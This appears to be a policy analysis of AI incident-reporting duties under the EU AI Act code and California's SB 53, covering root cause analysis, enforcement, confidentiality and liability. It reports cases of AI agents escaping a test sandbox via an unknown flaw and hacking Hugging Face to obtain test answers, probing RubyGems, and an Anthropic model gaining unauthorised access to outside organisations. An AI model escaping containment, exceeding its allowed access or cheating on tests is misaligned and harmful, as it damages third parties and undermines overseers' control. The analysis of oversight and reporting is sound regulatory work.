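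The code requires a root cause analysis in the final report, which is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. This analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company must also report related patterns, such as near misses, and keep its documentation for at least five years. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission's November 2025 template covers the same information.

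Commenting on the code's third draft, Ezell and colleagues complained that the EU had not explained how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. The final code specifies what the analysis must cover but still doesn't prescribe a method. A company could list ten contributing factors without doing a rerun to test whether changing any of them would have prevented the failure.

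The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. Its powers now include evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines. The Digital Omnibus also lets the AI Office order "access to, and explanations relating to" certain AI systems, and require companies to keep the relevant data. This power covers systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's own agents, but generally not another company's agent that runs on an OpenAI model. For the systems it covers, it comes closer to requiring an explanation than anything in Article 73.

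### The Hugging Face incident under EU and Californian rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the safety filters that normally block such activity. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

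OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but might not require reports of future incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies at all, arguing that its exemption for research covers such testing.

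California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires less than the EU's rules. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which involve actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face incident arguably doesn't qualify, mainly because it may not have shown that higher risk. They add that a company may need more information to decide whether an incident qualifies, even though reporting is meant to obtain that information. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

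The table shows what an investigator would get from a final report that follows the EU code, and from a Californian report if one were required.

| Information about the incident | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Date and description | Yes | Yes, briefly |
| Chain of events | Yes | Only what the description includes |
| Inputs that contributed | Yes, as OpenAI describes them | Not required |
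| Safeguards that failed | Yes, as OpenAI describes them | Not required |
| Related near misses | Yes, if monitoring found a pattern | Not required |
| Complete logs of the agents' actions | Only if the AI Office demands them | Not required |
| Means to rerun the test | Only if the AI Office demands them | Not required |
| Evidence that the fix works | Not specifically required | Not required |

Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's public statement left open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the agents' instructions had pushed them towards cheating, and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach. A good report under the code should answer most of these. But if OpenAI reported that the main cause was the missing safety filters, an investigator couldn't check this from the report alone. They would need to run the agents many times with the filters on and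 off, in a copy of the test environment that couldn't reach any real company.

Companies also influence what the authorities hear about. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI had not formally reported two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. The other involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed it and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, though the Act isn't entirely clear on how severe an incident has to be.

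In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

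The questions show that the Commission is following up, but outsiders can't yet tell whether the reporting rules have prevented an incident, because the rules have been enforceable for only four months and the answers aren't public.

### Objections to reporting, and replies

Companies object to the work involved. The Digital Omnibus acknowledges that the Act has been a heavier burden than expected, but attributes this to late standards and late preparation by national authorities rather than to incident reports in particular. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would distract a company from containing an incident, it could send a short notice first and the details later, which is roughly how the EU rules already work. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if the duty to report arises only from a company's own risk assessments,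 and the law sets no minimum for these, the company has a reason to do them less thoroughly.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem for learning from incidents. A full account of the Hugging Face incident might include an unpatched flaw, trade secrets and private data. The code lets companies redact reports where other EU laws require it, and the Act allows the EU to share information with other governments under confidentiality agreements. But if only officials read an explanation, other developers may repeat the failure, as hospitals repeat accidents that other hospitals have analysed. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, raised many of the most useful questions about the incident. A regulator could publish the general cause, such as an exploitable flaw in the test environment, and withhold the details until the company had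 fixed the flaw.

A written explanation can also help someone sue the company. The Commission's template makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a report showing that the company had ignored an earlier warning could be damaging even without an admission. The Digital Omnibus offers some protection, since the AI Office may use what it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the Act. That doesn't necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own records. Without protection like that given to the NTSB's accident reports under US law, a company's lawyers may prefer a report that is on time but vague about causes.

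Reports also achieve little if nobody analyses them, as England's hospitals found. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about AI reports that stay in a state agency with limited authority. The AI Office is likely to receive far fewer reports than the NHS, so its staff could probably read every one, but checking them is harder. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and call for the EU to develop the capacity to verify these declarations. To verify a root cause analysis, the EU would need to employ people who can obtain the logs, rerun the agent and test whether the stated cause made a difference.
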